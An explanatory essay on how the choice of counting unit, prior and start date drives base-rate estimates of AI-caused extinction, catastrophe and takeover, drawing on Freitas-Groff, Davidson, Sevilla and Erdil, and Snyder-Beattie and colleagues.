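# Counting Units and Denominators in Base Rates for AI Catastrophe

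## The parts of a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event among comparable past cases, which a forecaster takes as a first estimate for a new case. Insurers use base rates of accidents to price car policies, and good forecasters tend to start from a base rate before they consider what is particular to their question. In the 2020s, a few researchers began using base rates to estimate the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or some lesser catastrophe. To calculate a base rate, a forecaster needs to know how many times the event happened and how many times it could have happened. For AI catastrophe, most of the difficulty is in determining the second number.

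Human extinction has never happened. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so it has survived about 3,000 centuries, and a standard formula for events that have not yet occurred gives a probability of about 0.02% for extinction in the next century. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies the same formula to inventions instead of centuries. It counts the broad categories of past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, none of which did, and estimates a probability of about 5% for extinction from superhuman AI in the first fifty years after it arrives. The two estimates use the same fact and the same formula, but they differ by a factor of about 300.

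### What goes into the fraction

Road deaths illustrate the parts of a base rate clearly because the data are good. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died in American traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled.

The *event* is what one counts, here a death in a traffic crash. The *reference class* is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, here all traffic on US roads in 2025. An insurer would want a narrower class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of drivers who live in the same city, a class the insurer can refine by age or type of car.

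The *trial unit*, or counting unit, is what counts as one opportunity for the event. NHTSA uses 100 million vehicle miles, though a driver, a trip or a year would also work. The *denominator*, written n, is the number of past trials. Dividing 36,640 deaths by 1.10 deaths per unit gives an n of about 33,300 units, or 3.3 trillion miles.

*Exposure* is the amount of past or future opportunity for the event, measured in the chosen unit. The *forecast period* is the time the estimate covers. Suppose a rental company expects its cars to be driven 50 million miles next year. The forecast period is one year, the future exposure is half a unit, and the expected number of deaths at the base rate is 0.55. If nobody drove the cars that year, the forecast period would be the same, but the expected number of deaths would be zero. A forecast therefore needs its own count of *future trials*, written k,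 because the length of the forecast period doesn't determine future exposure. In the 5% figure for AI, k is one because superhuman AI is counted as one more category of threatening technology.

Choosing a reference class means deciding which cases resemble the new one. Choosing a unit is a separate decision about how to divide those cases up and count them, though the two are easy to confuse.

Crash rates for older drivers show that the class and the unit can each change while the other stays fixed. With the class fixed at American drivers in their seventies, the comparison with younger drivers depends on the unit. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Crash Rates for Drivers in their 70s Drop* (2020) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that, per licensed driver, they were less likely to be in a fatal crash than drivers in their prime working years.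 But according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026), fatal crash rates per mile climb noticeably from ages 70 to 74 and are highest from 85 on. Both can be true because older people drive fewer miles. With the unit fixed at the mile, the rate also depends on the class. AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017) found that drivers in their sixties were the safest by most measures and that 16- and 17-year-olds had the highest rate of crashes.

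Both units are useful. An insurer selling annual policies needs the rate per driver, while the rate per mile is more useful to a 75-year-old deciding whether to make a long trip. But miles are more closely tied to what produces the danger, which matters when conditions change. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Yearly snapshot* (2026) reports that between 1975 and 2024, US crash deaths fell by 44% per 100,000 people and by 64% per 100 million miles. These figures imply that Americans were driving about 56% more miles per head in 2024. The rate per person therefore understates the improvement in road safety, because the increase in driving offset part of it.

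The AI estimates involve the same kind of choice. Within the class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff gets 5% when he counts categories and about 0.6% when he counts individual inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the class used for such estimates. They call AI extinction "an event like no other" and think we can't learn from animal extinctions, industrial revolutions or past accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For car accidents, they suggest, a different dataset might shift the estimate by 20% or so. Someone who rejects their objection and accepts the class of threatening inventions still has to choose a unit, and that choice changes Freitas-Groff's estimate about eightfold.

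### Fixing the event

The forecaster first has to decide which event to count. In the AAA Foundation's figures, the youngest drivers have the most crashes per mile, but drivers aged 80 and over have the most driver deaths per mile. IIHS attributes the increased fatal risk among older drivers largely to frailty, because they are more likely to die of their injuries rather than much more likely to crash. Which age group is most dangerous therefore depends on whether the forecaster counts crashes or deaths.

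"AI catastrophe" can mean at least three different events. Extinction is the death of all humans. A catastrophe, in the narrower sense, is a loss of life above some stated threshold. Takeover is AI control of most of the resources that humans control now. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and note that these outcomes can overlap without being equivalent. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption supports a much weaker claim than evidence that it could kill everyone.

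The estimates for extinction and takeover also differ. Freitas-Groff pools several reference classes in different ways and gets averages of about 0.03% to 4% for AI-caused extinction by 2070. For the share of current human resources that AI would control, the averages are about 16% to 26%. He draws the second range from different records, such as the fraction of land that humans use and the assets that corporations and governments hold. A takeover in his sense need not kill anyone, and he allows that it could in theory increase human potential.

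Human extinction has the hardest record to interpret of the three. The count is zero, and it would be zero in any record, because only survivors can compile one. The record may therefore make the danger look smaller than it was. This effect is called *observation selection*.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, compiled a record of events with large death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 events since 1500 that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive, roughly one a decade. Eleven of them killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year. These rates cover catastrophes from any cause, and all 11 events were wars, famines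 or epidemics, so a forecaster needs a further argument to apply the rates to AI.

The 0.2% comes from a curve that Steinhardt fitted to the events above the 1% mark, on which an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. Steinhardt does not extend the curve to extinction, with good reason, because even a long record of one kind of event is a poor guide to a more extreme kind that it does not contain. At a death rate of 100%, the curve would give 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century, which is a hundred times the figure from counting centuries of survival. A species that faced a 2% chance of extinction every century would have had less than one chance in a trillion trillion of lasting 3,000 centuries. Observation selection weakens that argument somewhat, but the curve also fails at the lower end, where it predicts that fast events killing 0.1% of humanity should occur at about 20% a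 year, while the historical frequency is 8%.

### Estimating from a record of zero

The simplest base rate is x/n, the number of events divided by the number of trials. For human extinction, this rate is zero whatever we count as a trial, because it has never happened. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the base rate to be zero and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero.

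A starting probability of literally zero cannot work. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate. The plain ratio of events to trials is also zero whether there has been one uneventful trial or 3,000, although the longer record is better evidence of safety. If "zero" in the post means "very small", the forecaster still has to work out how small.

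The classic repair is Laplace's rule of succession. As Zabell (1989) sets it out, the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the event has some unknown probability p on each of them, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Each value of p then gains or loses weight according to how well it fits the record of x events in n trials, and the average over the new weights is the probability of the event on the next trial:

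(x + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. The philosopher of science John D. Norton recounts that Laplace took history to go back five thousand years and counted it in days. With about 1.8 million sunrises and no failures, his rule puts the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million.

Freitas-Groff's figures use a close relative, the *Jeffreys estimate*:

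(x + 0.5)/(n + 1)

It differs from Laplace's rule only in its starting assumption, or prior. It uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, instead of weighting all values equally. For an event that has never happened, the estimate is 1/(2n + 2), which is more than half of Laplace's estimate but approaches half as n grows. Both formulas treat the trials as *exchangeable*, meaning so alike, given what is known, that their order or identity would not change the estimate.

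One way to read Laplace's rule is that it adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. (The Jeffreys estimate adds half of each.) Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, call the addition a "virtual success" and warn that it makes the rule too aggressive where there is already good reason to expect a long wait. How much it matters depends on what else is in the numerator:

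| Record | x | n | x/n | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events killing 1% of humanity, by year since 1500 | 11 | 520 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Human extinction, by century | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.017% | 0.033% |
| Human extinction, by category of threatening technology | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5.0% | 9.1% |

(Nine is the number of categories that yields Freitas-Groff's 5% under his formula.) The choice of prior has little effect when there are 11 real events, but when there are none, the entire numerator is an assumption and history affects the estimate only through n. Freitas-Groff notes that his extinction estimates from inventions depend heavily on the prior, and he suggests treating them as something like an upper bound because they ignore everything else known about human survival.

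Sevilla and Erdil give a hypothetical example in which a seismograph has run for ten years in a region and recorded no earthquakes. With years as the unit, x is 0 and n is 10, so the chance of an earthquake next year is 1/12 (8.3%) by Laplace's rule and 1/22 (4.5%) by the Jeffreys estimate. If no earthquake occurs next year, the Jeffreys estimate for the year after falls to 1/24 (4.2%). If one does occur, the estimate rises to 1.5/12 (12.5%).

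Suppose the local architects want to know the chance of at least one earthquake in the next decade. If we count each year as a trial and lower the estimate a little after each quiet year, Laplace's rule gives 48% and Jeffreys's rule gives 29%. If we instead count the past quiet decade as one trial and the coming decade as another, the same seismograph readings give 33% by Laplace's rule and 25% by Jeffreys's.

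Sevilla and Erdil call this dependence on the slicing absurd. The effect is large for Laplace's rule but only about four percentage points for the Jeffreys estimate, far too little to explain the 300-fold gap between 0.02% and 5%. That gap comes from how much new exposure AI adds under each count, relative to the exposure humanity has already survived.

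## Why changing the counting unit changes the probability

The Jeffreys estimate covers only the next trial. A forecast for AI may cover many, so we need the chance of at least one event in k trials. It is easiest to calculate the chance of no events in those trials and subtract it from 1.

### From one trial to k trials

After n uneventful trials, the chance of the event on the next trial is 0.5/(n + 1), so the chance that the next trial is also uneventful is (n + 0.5)/(n + 1). If it does pass quietly, the record now holds n + 1 uneventful trials, and the chance that the following one passes quietly is (n + 1.5)/(n + 2). Multiplying the two fractions gives the chance that both are uneventful. Carrying on in this way for k trials gives the formula:

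P(at least one event in k trials) = 1 − the product of (n + i + 0.5)/(n + i + 1), for i from 0 to k − 1

Each fraction in the product is slightly closer to 1 than the one before it, because each quiet trial is a little more evidence of safety. Leaving this out gives too high a probability. For example, Freitas-Groff's lower estimate of 0.61% comes from counting 81 past inventions as uneventful trials. If 100 more trials are coming, multiplying 0.61% by 100 gives 61%, and compounding a constant 0.61% chance gives 46%. The formula, which lowers the chance after each quiet trial, gives 33%.

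When n is large, the product has a simple approximation, and Laplace's rule shows where it comes from. Under that rule the fractions are (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), or roughly n/(n + k). The Jeffreys fractions fall short of 1 by about half as much as Laplace's. When the shortfalls are small, halving all of them is nearly the same as taking the square root of the whole product, so the chance of at least one event is approximately

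1 − √(n/(n + k))

For 81 past trials and 100 future ones, this gives 33.1%, against 33.0% from the full product.

The approximation depends only on k/n, the ratio of future exposure to past exposure. If future exposure is a hundredth of what we have already survived, the chance of the event is about 0.5%. The chance is 4.7% at a tenth, 29% at an equal amount, and 70% at ten times as much. For small ratios, the chance is about half the ratio.

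Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, reached the same result by simulation for a wider family of priors. He was forecasting when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but the same mathematics applies to waiting for any event that has never happened. He found that after a long enough run of failures, every prior in the family behaves like a power law. So the chance of success in the next 20 years, after 20 years of failure, should equal the chance in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson thinks this is reasonable late in a long record but not near its beginning.

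### Finer slices and different measures

Because only the ratio matters, we can divide the same exposure into smaller trials without changing the probability much. If a trial is a year, humanity has had about 300,000, and the formula gives 0.017% for the next 100. If a trial is a century, humanity has had about 3,000, and the formula again gives 0.017% for the next one. Days or minutes would give the same figure. Sevilla and Erdil let the trial length approach zero under Laplace's rule and find that, after T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is exactly T/(T + t), which doesn't depend on the counting unit.

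The probability rises when we count inventions or major transitions instead of centuries. After 81 inventions without a catastrophe, the estimate for the next one is 0.61%, about 37 times the figure for a century. If we count major transitions in human history, such as those to farming and to industry, there have been two so far, and the estimate for the next one is 16.7%, a thousand times the figure for a century.

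Under Davidson's test, a change of unit is trivial if it leaves the ratio of trials between any two periods unchanged. Going from years to centuries is trivial because every century contains 100 years, but going from centuries to inventions is not, because threatening inventions have not arrived at a steady pace.

If the inventions had arrived steadily, switching the unit from centuries to inventions would not matter. Spread evenly over 3,000 centuries, 81 inventions would come to one every 37 centuries. The forecaster would then expect 1/37 of an invention in the next century, and the ratio of future to past exposure would still be one in 3,000. The estimate rises to 0.61% because he expects a whole threatening invention, AI, within the forecast period. He is treating the arrival of AI as equal to 37 average centuries of past danger. Someone who counts AI as a third transition is treating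 it as equal to 1,500 centuries. Both numbers come from the forecaster's choice of unit, which is a claim about what produces the danger, rather than from the formula.

### How much the prior matters

With no extinctions in the record, one might expect the prior to matter more than the unit. Between the two standard priors, it matters less:

| Unit | Past trials | Future trials | Jeffreys | Laplace |
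|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 300,000 | 100 | 0.017% | 0.033% |
| Centuries | 3,000 | 1 | 0.017% | 0.033% |
| Threatening inventions | 81 | 1 | 0.61% | 1.2% |
| Major transitions | 2 | 1 | 16.7% | 25% |

Using Laplace's rule instead of the Jeffreys prior at most doubles the estimate, while counting transitions instead of centuries multiplies it by a thousand. Davidson found a similar but weaker pattern when he varied the inputs to a forecast of AGI by 2036. The probability ranged from 11% to 20% when he switched between the Jeffreys and Laplace priors, and from 14% to 71% when he changed the definition of a trial. The 71% came from counting each year of work by a single researcher as a trial.

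But he warns against trusting those values, because both priors give a 50% chance of success on the very first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a shorter companion to his report, shows how odd that is with two examples. When a second country acquired nuclear weapons in 1949, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a nuclear war the following year at 50%. It would also have given even odds that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse within a year of opening.

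Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability from common sense and comparable cases. If that probability is f and the prior contains v virtual events, then after n uneventful trials the chance on the next one is

1/(1/f + n/v)

Setting f to 1/2 and v to 0.5 gives the Jeffreys estimate. Suppose instead that a forecaster, before seeing any record, gives a threatening invention a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. With v still at 0.5, the 81 uneventful inventions lower this only to one in 1,162, or 0.086%, a seventh of the Jeffreys figure. That estimate comes almost entirely from the forecaster's initial judgment. When Davidson lowered f from 50% to one in 10,000, his probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 20% to 0.1%, a wider relative spread than any other input produced.

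A prior can also allow for the possibility that the event will never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes a rule of this kind proposed by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and notes that Harold Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule for finite populations a year later. In Haldane's version, the chance that the next trial is uneventful is

(n + 1)(n + 3)/(n + 2)²

If half the starting weight goes on the event being impossible and the other half is spread evenly, as in Laplace's rule, the event's chance is 1/(n + 2)², which shrinks much faster as the record grows. After 81 inventions it is about 0.015%, some 40 times lower than the Jeffreys estimate. After 3,000 centuries it is about one in nine million.

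So the choice of unit matters more than the choice of prior only for a forecaster who has already settled on a prior that starts at even odds and gives no weight to the possibility that the event can never happen. Haldane's rule fits poorly when extinction is counted by century, because few people believe that humans cannot go extinct. It is easier to defend when the unit is inventions, because someone might seriously believe that no invention could kill everyone.

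Very short records are a further exception, because both the choice between Jeffreys and Laplace and the slicing visibly change the result. With two transitions behind us and one ahead, the Jeffreys prior gives 16.7% and Laplace's gives 25%. Cutting each transition into ever finer stages raises these figures to about 18.4% and 33%. Slicing can matter even more when there is no record at all. For the first ten years of AGI research, Davidson calculates that Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance of success if a trial is two years, 91% if it is one year and 99% if it is a month. Sevilla and Erdil's formula removes the dependence on slicing but doesn't solve the problem of having so short a record, and they advise against using it when the past record is much shorter than the forecast period.

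### How many trials AI adds

The calculations so far count AI as a single invention or a single transition, so k = 1. Forecasters often adopt this value without comment, although the choice of k can affect the probability as much as the choice of unit. With the same event, prior and record of 81 past inventions, counting AI as one trial gives a probability of 0.61%, counting it as ten gives 5.6%, and counting it as 100 gives about 33%.

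A forecaster has to count past and future trials by the same rule. One argument for a large k is that companies will build many AI systems, any of which could go wrong, but past inventions came in many versions too. If we split AI into 100 systems and also split each of the 81 inventions into 100 versions, then n is 8,100, k is 100, and the probability is 0.61% again. It is 33% only when we split AI into 100 systems and count each past invention once.

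A large k can pass this check. AI might speed up research enough to produce 100 further inventions, each threatening enough to have been counted separately among the 81. In that case 100 is the right count, which gives 33%.

The number of trials can also be zero. If nobody builds superhuman AI during the forecast period, AI adds no trial, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of arriving should halve the 0.61%. More generally, someone unsure about k should calculate the probability for each value and average the results. If k is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the average is about 17%. Putting the average k of about 50 into the formula instead gives 21%, which is too high because each added trial raises the probability by less than the one before.

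Freitas-Groff's tables show how much a risk per trial can differ from a risk per period. He extrapolates from the record of AI incidents to an average chance of about one in a million that a given AI invention leads to an incident killing eight billion people. His average chance of AI killing that many people over fifty years is about 0.07%, roughly 640 times higher. He calls the extrapolation tenuous, and neither figure deserves much weight. Still, quoting the risk per invention as the risk for the next fifty years would understate his estimate by that factor.

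### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant chance of success per trial, which Davidson admits is unrealistic. To test how much this matters, he compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so success is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. He set both models to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years, and after a few decades their yearly probabilities agreed to within a factor of two. He does not regard this as conclusive, and it is only limited reassurance for estimates of catastrophe, because researchers are working towards AGI, whereas the danger from one invention may have little to do with the danger from the previous one.

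A reader commenting on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that technology improves over time, which should make AGI more likely with each year that passes. A similar objection applies to catastrophe if newer technologies are more powerful than older ones. A forecaster can allow for this by counting a more dangerous technology as more trials. If AI is as dangerous as ten typical past inventions, it counts as ten trials, which gives a probability of 5.6%. The number of trials then already reflects AI's danger, so a forecaster who also raises the danger of each trial for the same reason counts that reason twice.

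The trials also have to be independent, meaning that for any given true chance, the outcome of one trial does not affect the outcome of another. Suppose the 100 future trials are copies of one AI model. A hidden flaw that would make one copy dangerous would probably make the others dangerous too. In the extreme case, they all fail or none do, and the 100 copies amount to a single trial with a risk of 0.61% instead of 33%. Non-identical systems that share training data or methods would have a risk somewhere in between.

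Finally, the formula treats each past trial as complete. That is true of past centuries, but an invention can remain dangerous long after it appears. Nuclear weapons have not caused human extinction since 1945, but they still could, so counting them as a trial that humanity has survived makes the estimate too low. If only 40 of the 81 inventions count as complete trials, the estimate for one more invention doubles to 1.2%. The same correction is larger in absolute terms for transitions, because there are few of them. If one of the two past transitions is still under way, n falls to one and the estimate rises from 16.7% to 25%.

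## Counting by years and by other measures of time

Counting by years avoids the problem of unfinished trials, because every past year is over. It also gives the longest record, 300,000 years without human extinction, so the average yearly chance of extinction was probably very small. If it had been one in 10,000, humans would have had about one chance in ten trillion of surviving this long. At one in 100,000, the chance of surviving would have been 5%, and at one in a million, 74%.

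### What survival shows about natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this argument into limits on the yearly risk from natural causes. They assumed a constant rate of extinction, μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

They then looked for values of μ at which humanity's survival to date would be implausible. Taking the age of the species as 200,000 years, they concluded that the yearly risk is likely to be below one in 87,000 and almost certain to be below one in 14,000. The chance of surviving that long is about one in ten at the first rate and one in a million at the second. These limits describe how well each rate fits the record, not the probability that the true rate is that high, which also depends on a prior.

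If the danger rose and fell over time instead of staying constant, the same limits apply to its average. The method also covers hazards that nobody has identified, whereas a list of asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers could leave something out.

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three authors, gives best guesses as well as limits in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Freitas-Groff tabulates the midpoints of Ord's best-guess ranges for three records of different lengths. Multiplying by 100 gives the risk per century:

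| Start of the record | Ord's figure, per year | Ord's figure, per century | Likely upper limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025% | 0.12% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010% | 0.039% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0015% | 0.012% |

Ord's first two figures match the Jeffreys estimates for records of 200,000 and 500,000 years. Counting 3,000 centuries gives 0.017%, which falls between them.

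Starting the count earlier gives a lower estimate of risk but includes years less like the present. Two million years ago, members of *Homo* had a smaller range and simpler tools, and may have been easier to wipe out. Counting from then also changes the event from the extinction of a species to the extinction of a genus. Several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived, so the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about any one species than its length suggests. Still, all three of Ord's figures put the natural risk below one in 4,000 per century, and the choice among them matters much less than whether any of them applies to AI.

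### Could a long record be misleading?

Observation selection might make these figures too low. Suppose early humans had to develop language, writing and science before anyone could date fossils and work out how long the species had survived. If that usually takes 200,000 years, anyone who studies the record will find a long history of survival, even in a very dangerous world.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. In their simplest model, humans become able to study their own history through a single chance development, which is equally likely to happen in any year. The distortion is greatest when that development is so rare that humans would normally wait far longer than 200,000 years for it. The likelihood of a rate μ then changes from e^(−μt) to

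(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

This loosens the limits surprisingly little, from one in 87,000 to about one in 51,000, and from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. In a very dangerous world, the few lineages that produce scientists must produce them early. If humans typically lasted 1,000 years and typically needed a million years to develop science, those who managed it would have done so after about 1,000 years on average. Their record of survival would be short, so a long record is still evidence of safety.

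That reasoning fails if science cannot arrive early. In the most extreme model, science always takes a fixed time, τ, to arrive, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). Surviving the first τ years then provides no evidence about the risk. If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival count as evidence, and the record can no longer rule out a yearly risk of one in 10,000. Models with many necessary steps, or with a chance of success that rises steeply over time, give nearly the same result.

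The paper argues that such models are implausible because they leave almost no room for luck in how fast a culture develops. In these models, the record is as misleading as critics fear only if the chance of science developing within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. The paper also cites archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while the wider shift to modern behaviour in Europe and western Asia came about 45,000 years ago. If some groups were 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing of cultural development wasn't fixed.

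Dating fossils is far more advanced than making art, though, and no group developed science early, so it is reasonable to think that some minimum time was necessary. But the record would be worthless only if that minimum took up nearly all of it. A fixed wait of 100,000 years would halve the useful record and so double the limits, to about one in 43,000 and one in 7,000.

Other evidence is less exposed to this problem. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. The typical lifetimes of other species also fit the limits. What happened to other species hundreds of millions of years ago had little to do with whether humans would later develop science. The survival argument therefore holds up well for natural hazards.

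### The years before AI

Using the same record to estimate the risk from AI invites an obvious objection. Its premises are:

1. A past year counts as a trial for a hazard only if the hazard was present in that year and could have caused the event.
2. Advanced AI was not present in any of the 300,000 years of the record.
3. When n is zero, a base rate consists entirely of its prior.

It follows that the record contains no trials of advanced AI, and that human survival puts no direct limit on the risk from it.

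The first premise matters most. By the same principle, a year in which nobody drives is irrelevant to the danger of driving. A forecaster can try to avoid the premise by changing the event from "extinction by AI" to "extinction from any cause", for which every past year is a trial. But she then has to treat the coming century as exchangeable with past ones, and the arrival of advanced AI is a reason to think it isn't. The fact that humans have met new hazards before is a reason to count new hazards instead of years, and the thousands of years in which nothing new appeared would still add no trials.

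The second premise is harder to dispute. Someone who thinks today's systems already count as advanced could add a few years to n, but that many years without a catastrophe is a very short record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the principle behind the objection. They apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they name artificial general intelligence among the possible dangers of future technology. Their example of a modern hazard that could exceed the limits is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk that year of at least one in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but we can't refute it using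 200,000 years in which nuclear weapons didn't exist.

Survival does give some information about old dangers that people have made worse. According to the paper, for a natural disease to pose a one in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions such as air travel would have to have raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, or 870 on the most optimistic limit. The same calculation can't be done for AI because there is no natural risk to multiply.

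### Are humans hard to kill?

Even if all this is true, the survival record may still be useful. For AI to cause extinction, it must first cause a disaster, and the disaster must then kill everyone. The years before AI contain no evidence about the first step, but they may contain some about the second. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, explains why the second step is difficult. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across all the environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and defeat human attempts to understand and respond to it. Freitas-Groff similarly argues for starting from how difficult human extinction is in general.

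The long record of human survival supports a much weaker conclusion about the chance that a disaster, once it happens, kills everyone than about the yearly risk of extinction. Most of the record's 3,000 centuries had no disaster, so they don't show how well humans survive one. For example, on one estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years. Humans would then have lived through about 18 of them. The Jeffreys estimate of the chance that the next one kills everyone is 0.5/19, or 2.6%, which is about 150 times the 0.017% risk of extinction per century.

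Freitas-Groff's figures for known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks, follow the same pattern. The average chance of extinction is about 0.005% over fifty years but 0.12% each time a threatening event occurs, which is about 23 times higher. The risk per event is the better starting point for estimating what would happen if AI did cause a disaster.

Even that may be too low. Freitas-Groff thinks that killing every human by accident is difficult, and that AI could be more dangerous than accidental threats because it could pursue goals. An island that escapes a pandemic because no ships call there has less protection against an opponent that wants to reach it. *Extinction of the human species* adds that new technology will probably make more devastating weapons possible. So the difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to rate extinction as less likely than a smaller catastrophe,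 but the survival record can't show how much less likely, and it has even less bearing on takeover.

### Starting the count in 1945

If the first 300,000 years contain no trials of modern dangers, a forecaster might begin when those dangers did. The year 1945 is a natural choice for extinction caused by human technology, since it was the year of the first nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 2026 there were 81 years without extinction. With another 100 to come, the Jeffreys formula gives a 33% chance of extinction in that time, about 2,000 times the figure from the full record. (The 81 years match the number of inventions in Freitas-Groff's count only by coincidence.)

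Other start dates give other answers. Davidson considered several for AI research. They range from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, to 2000, when roughly enough computing power to match a human brain first became affordable. Applying the Jeffreys formula to extinction with the same dates gives:

| Start of the count | Past years | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years |
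|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | 300,000 | 0.017% |
| 5000 BC | 7,025 | 0.7% |
| 1650 | 376 | 11% |
| 1945 | 81 | 33% |
| 1956 | 70 | 36% |
| 2000 | 26 | 54% |

The figures at the bottom of the table come mostly from the prior's even odds on the first trial. In 1945, that prior would have implied a 94% chance of extinction by 2026. A forecaster who kept the Jeffreys prior's half a virtual event but gave the first year a one in 1,000 chance of extinction would now put the chance over the next 100 years at about 8%.

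Davidson found the same interaction in his forecasts of AGI by 2036. When he gave the first year of research a 1 in 50 chance of success, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raised his forecast from 12% to 19%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the forecast was 1.5% for both start dates. A late start matters most when the initial estimate is high, because there has been little time to revise it.

Davidson took a middle way between counting every ancient year and counting none. He gave early years less weight because technology changed so slowly in them. He tried weighting years by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress, with the average year since 1956 counting as one trial. Under these weightings, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials. If a forecaster uses those weights for extinction and counts each coming year as one trial,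 the chance of extinction over the next 100 years is 14% to 18%. These estimates vary less than those in the table, but they depend on the assumption that danger grows in step with population or technology.

None of these figures is specific to AI. The original objection also applies to the years since 1945, because people lived with nuclear weapons in that period but not with advanced AI. If the count starts with advanced AI, there is almost no past to count.

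### Clocks that measure research and computation

Calendar years pass at the same rate however hard people work on a technology. Davidson therefore made his forecasts of AGI by 2036 with three different definitions of a trial:

- **Calendar time:** one year of AI research.
- **Research effort:** a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI.
- **Computation:** a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system.

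His central forecasts were 4% counting by calendar time, 8% by research effort and 15% by computation. His highest forecasts, which combined an optimistic first-trial probability with a start in 2000, were 12%, 25% and 28% respectively.

Davidson used percentage increases because he was unsure, by many factors of ten, how much work AGI would take. If each researcher-year were a trial, the number of trials per year in a fast-growing field would rise without limit. Even after a million years of failure, the model would give the next year as high a chance of success as ever. With percentage increases, a field that grows at a steady rate produces the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field produces more. Davidson treated 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research since 1930, as the normal rate. He estimated that AI research was growing at 11%, which gives about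 two and a half times as many trials per year and raises the forecast from 4% to 8%.

Changing the measure of time explains only part of the increase to 15%. With a start in 1956, Davidson got about 10%. Most of the remaining increase came from giving half the weight to a later start, when the computing power to run a human brain first became affordable.

The effect of the choice of clock also depends on the first-trial probability. By Davidson's figures, the largest amount of computation grew by about 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, and he expected another three to six by 2036. Future exposure measured in computation was therefore 19% to 36% of past exposure, compared with 25% for calendar years. The two clocks can still give different forecasts despite these similar ratios. Davidson's central estimate gave the first calendar year of research only a one in 300 chance of success,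 which 64 years of failure reduce to one in 364. When past failures lower the probability so little, the forecast depends mainly on the number of trials still to come, and a faster clock counts more trials in the same period.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's work, notes that he based the first-trial probability on a subjective choice of comparable cases. It is also unclear what the first trial was. Researchers who set out to build AGI in 1956 had essentially no chance of finishing that year, because too much of what they needed did not yet exist. Davidson accepts that success was very unlikely at first and suggests starting later, perhaps in 1966, but he concedes that the chance would have risen gradually, so no particular year marks the start. The choice is even more arbitrary when trials are measured by computation. His first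 trial is then an increase in spending from $1 to $1.01 at 1956 prices, though starting at $10 or $100 would add only one or two percentage points to the forecast.

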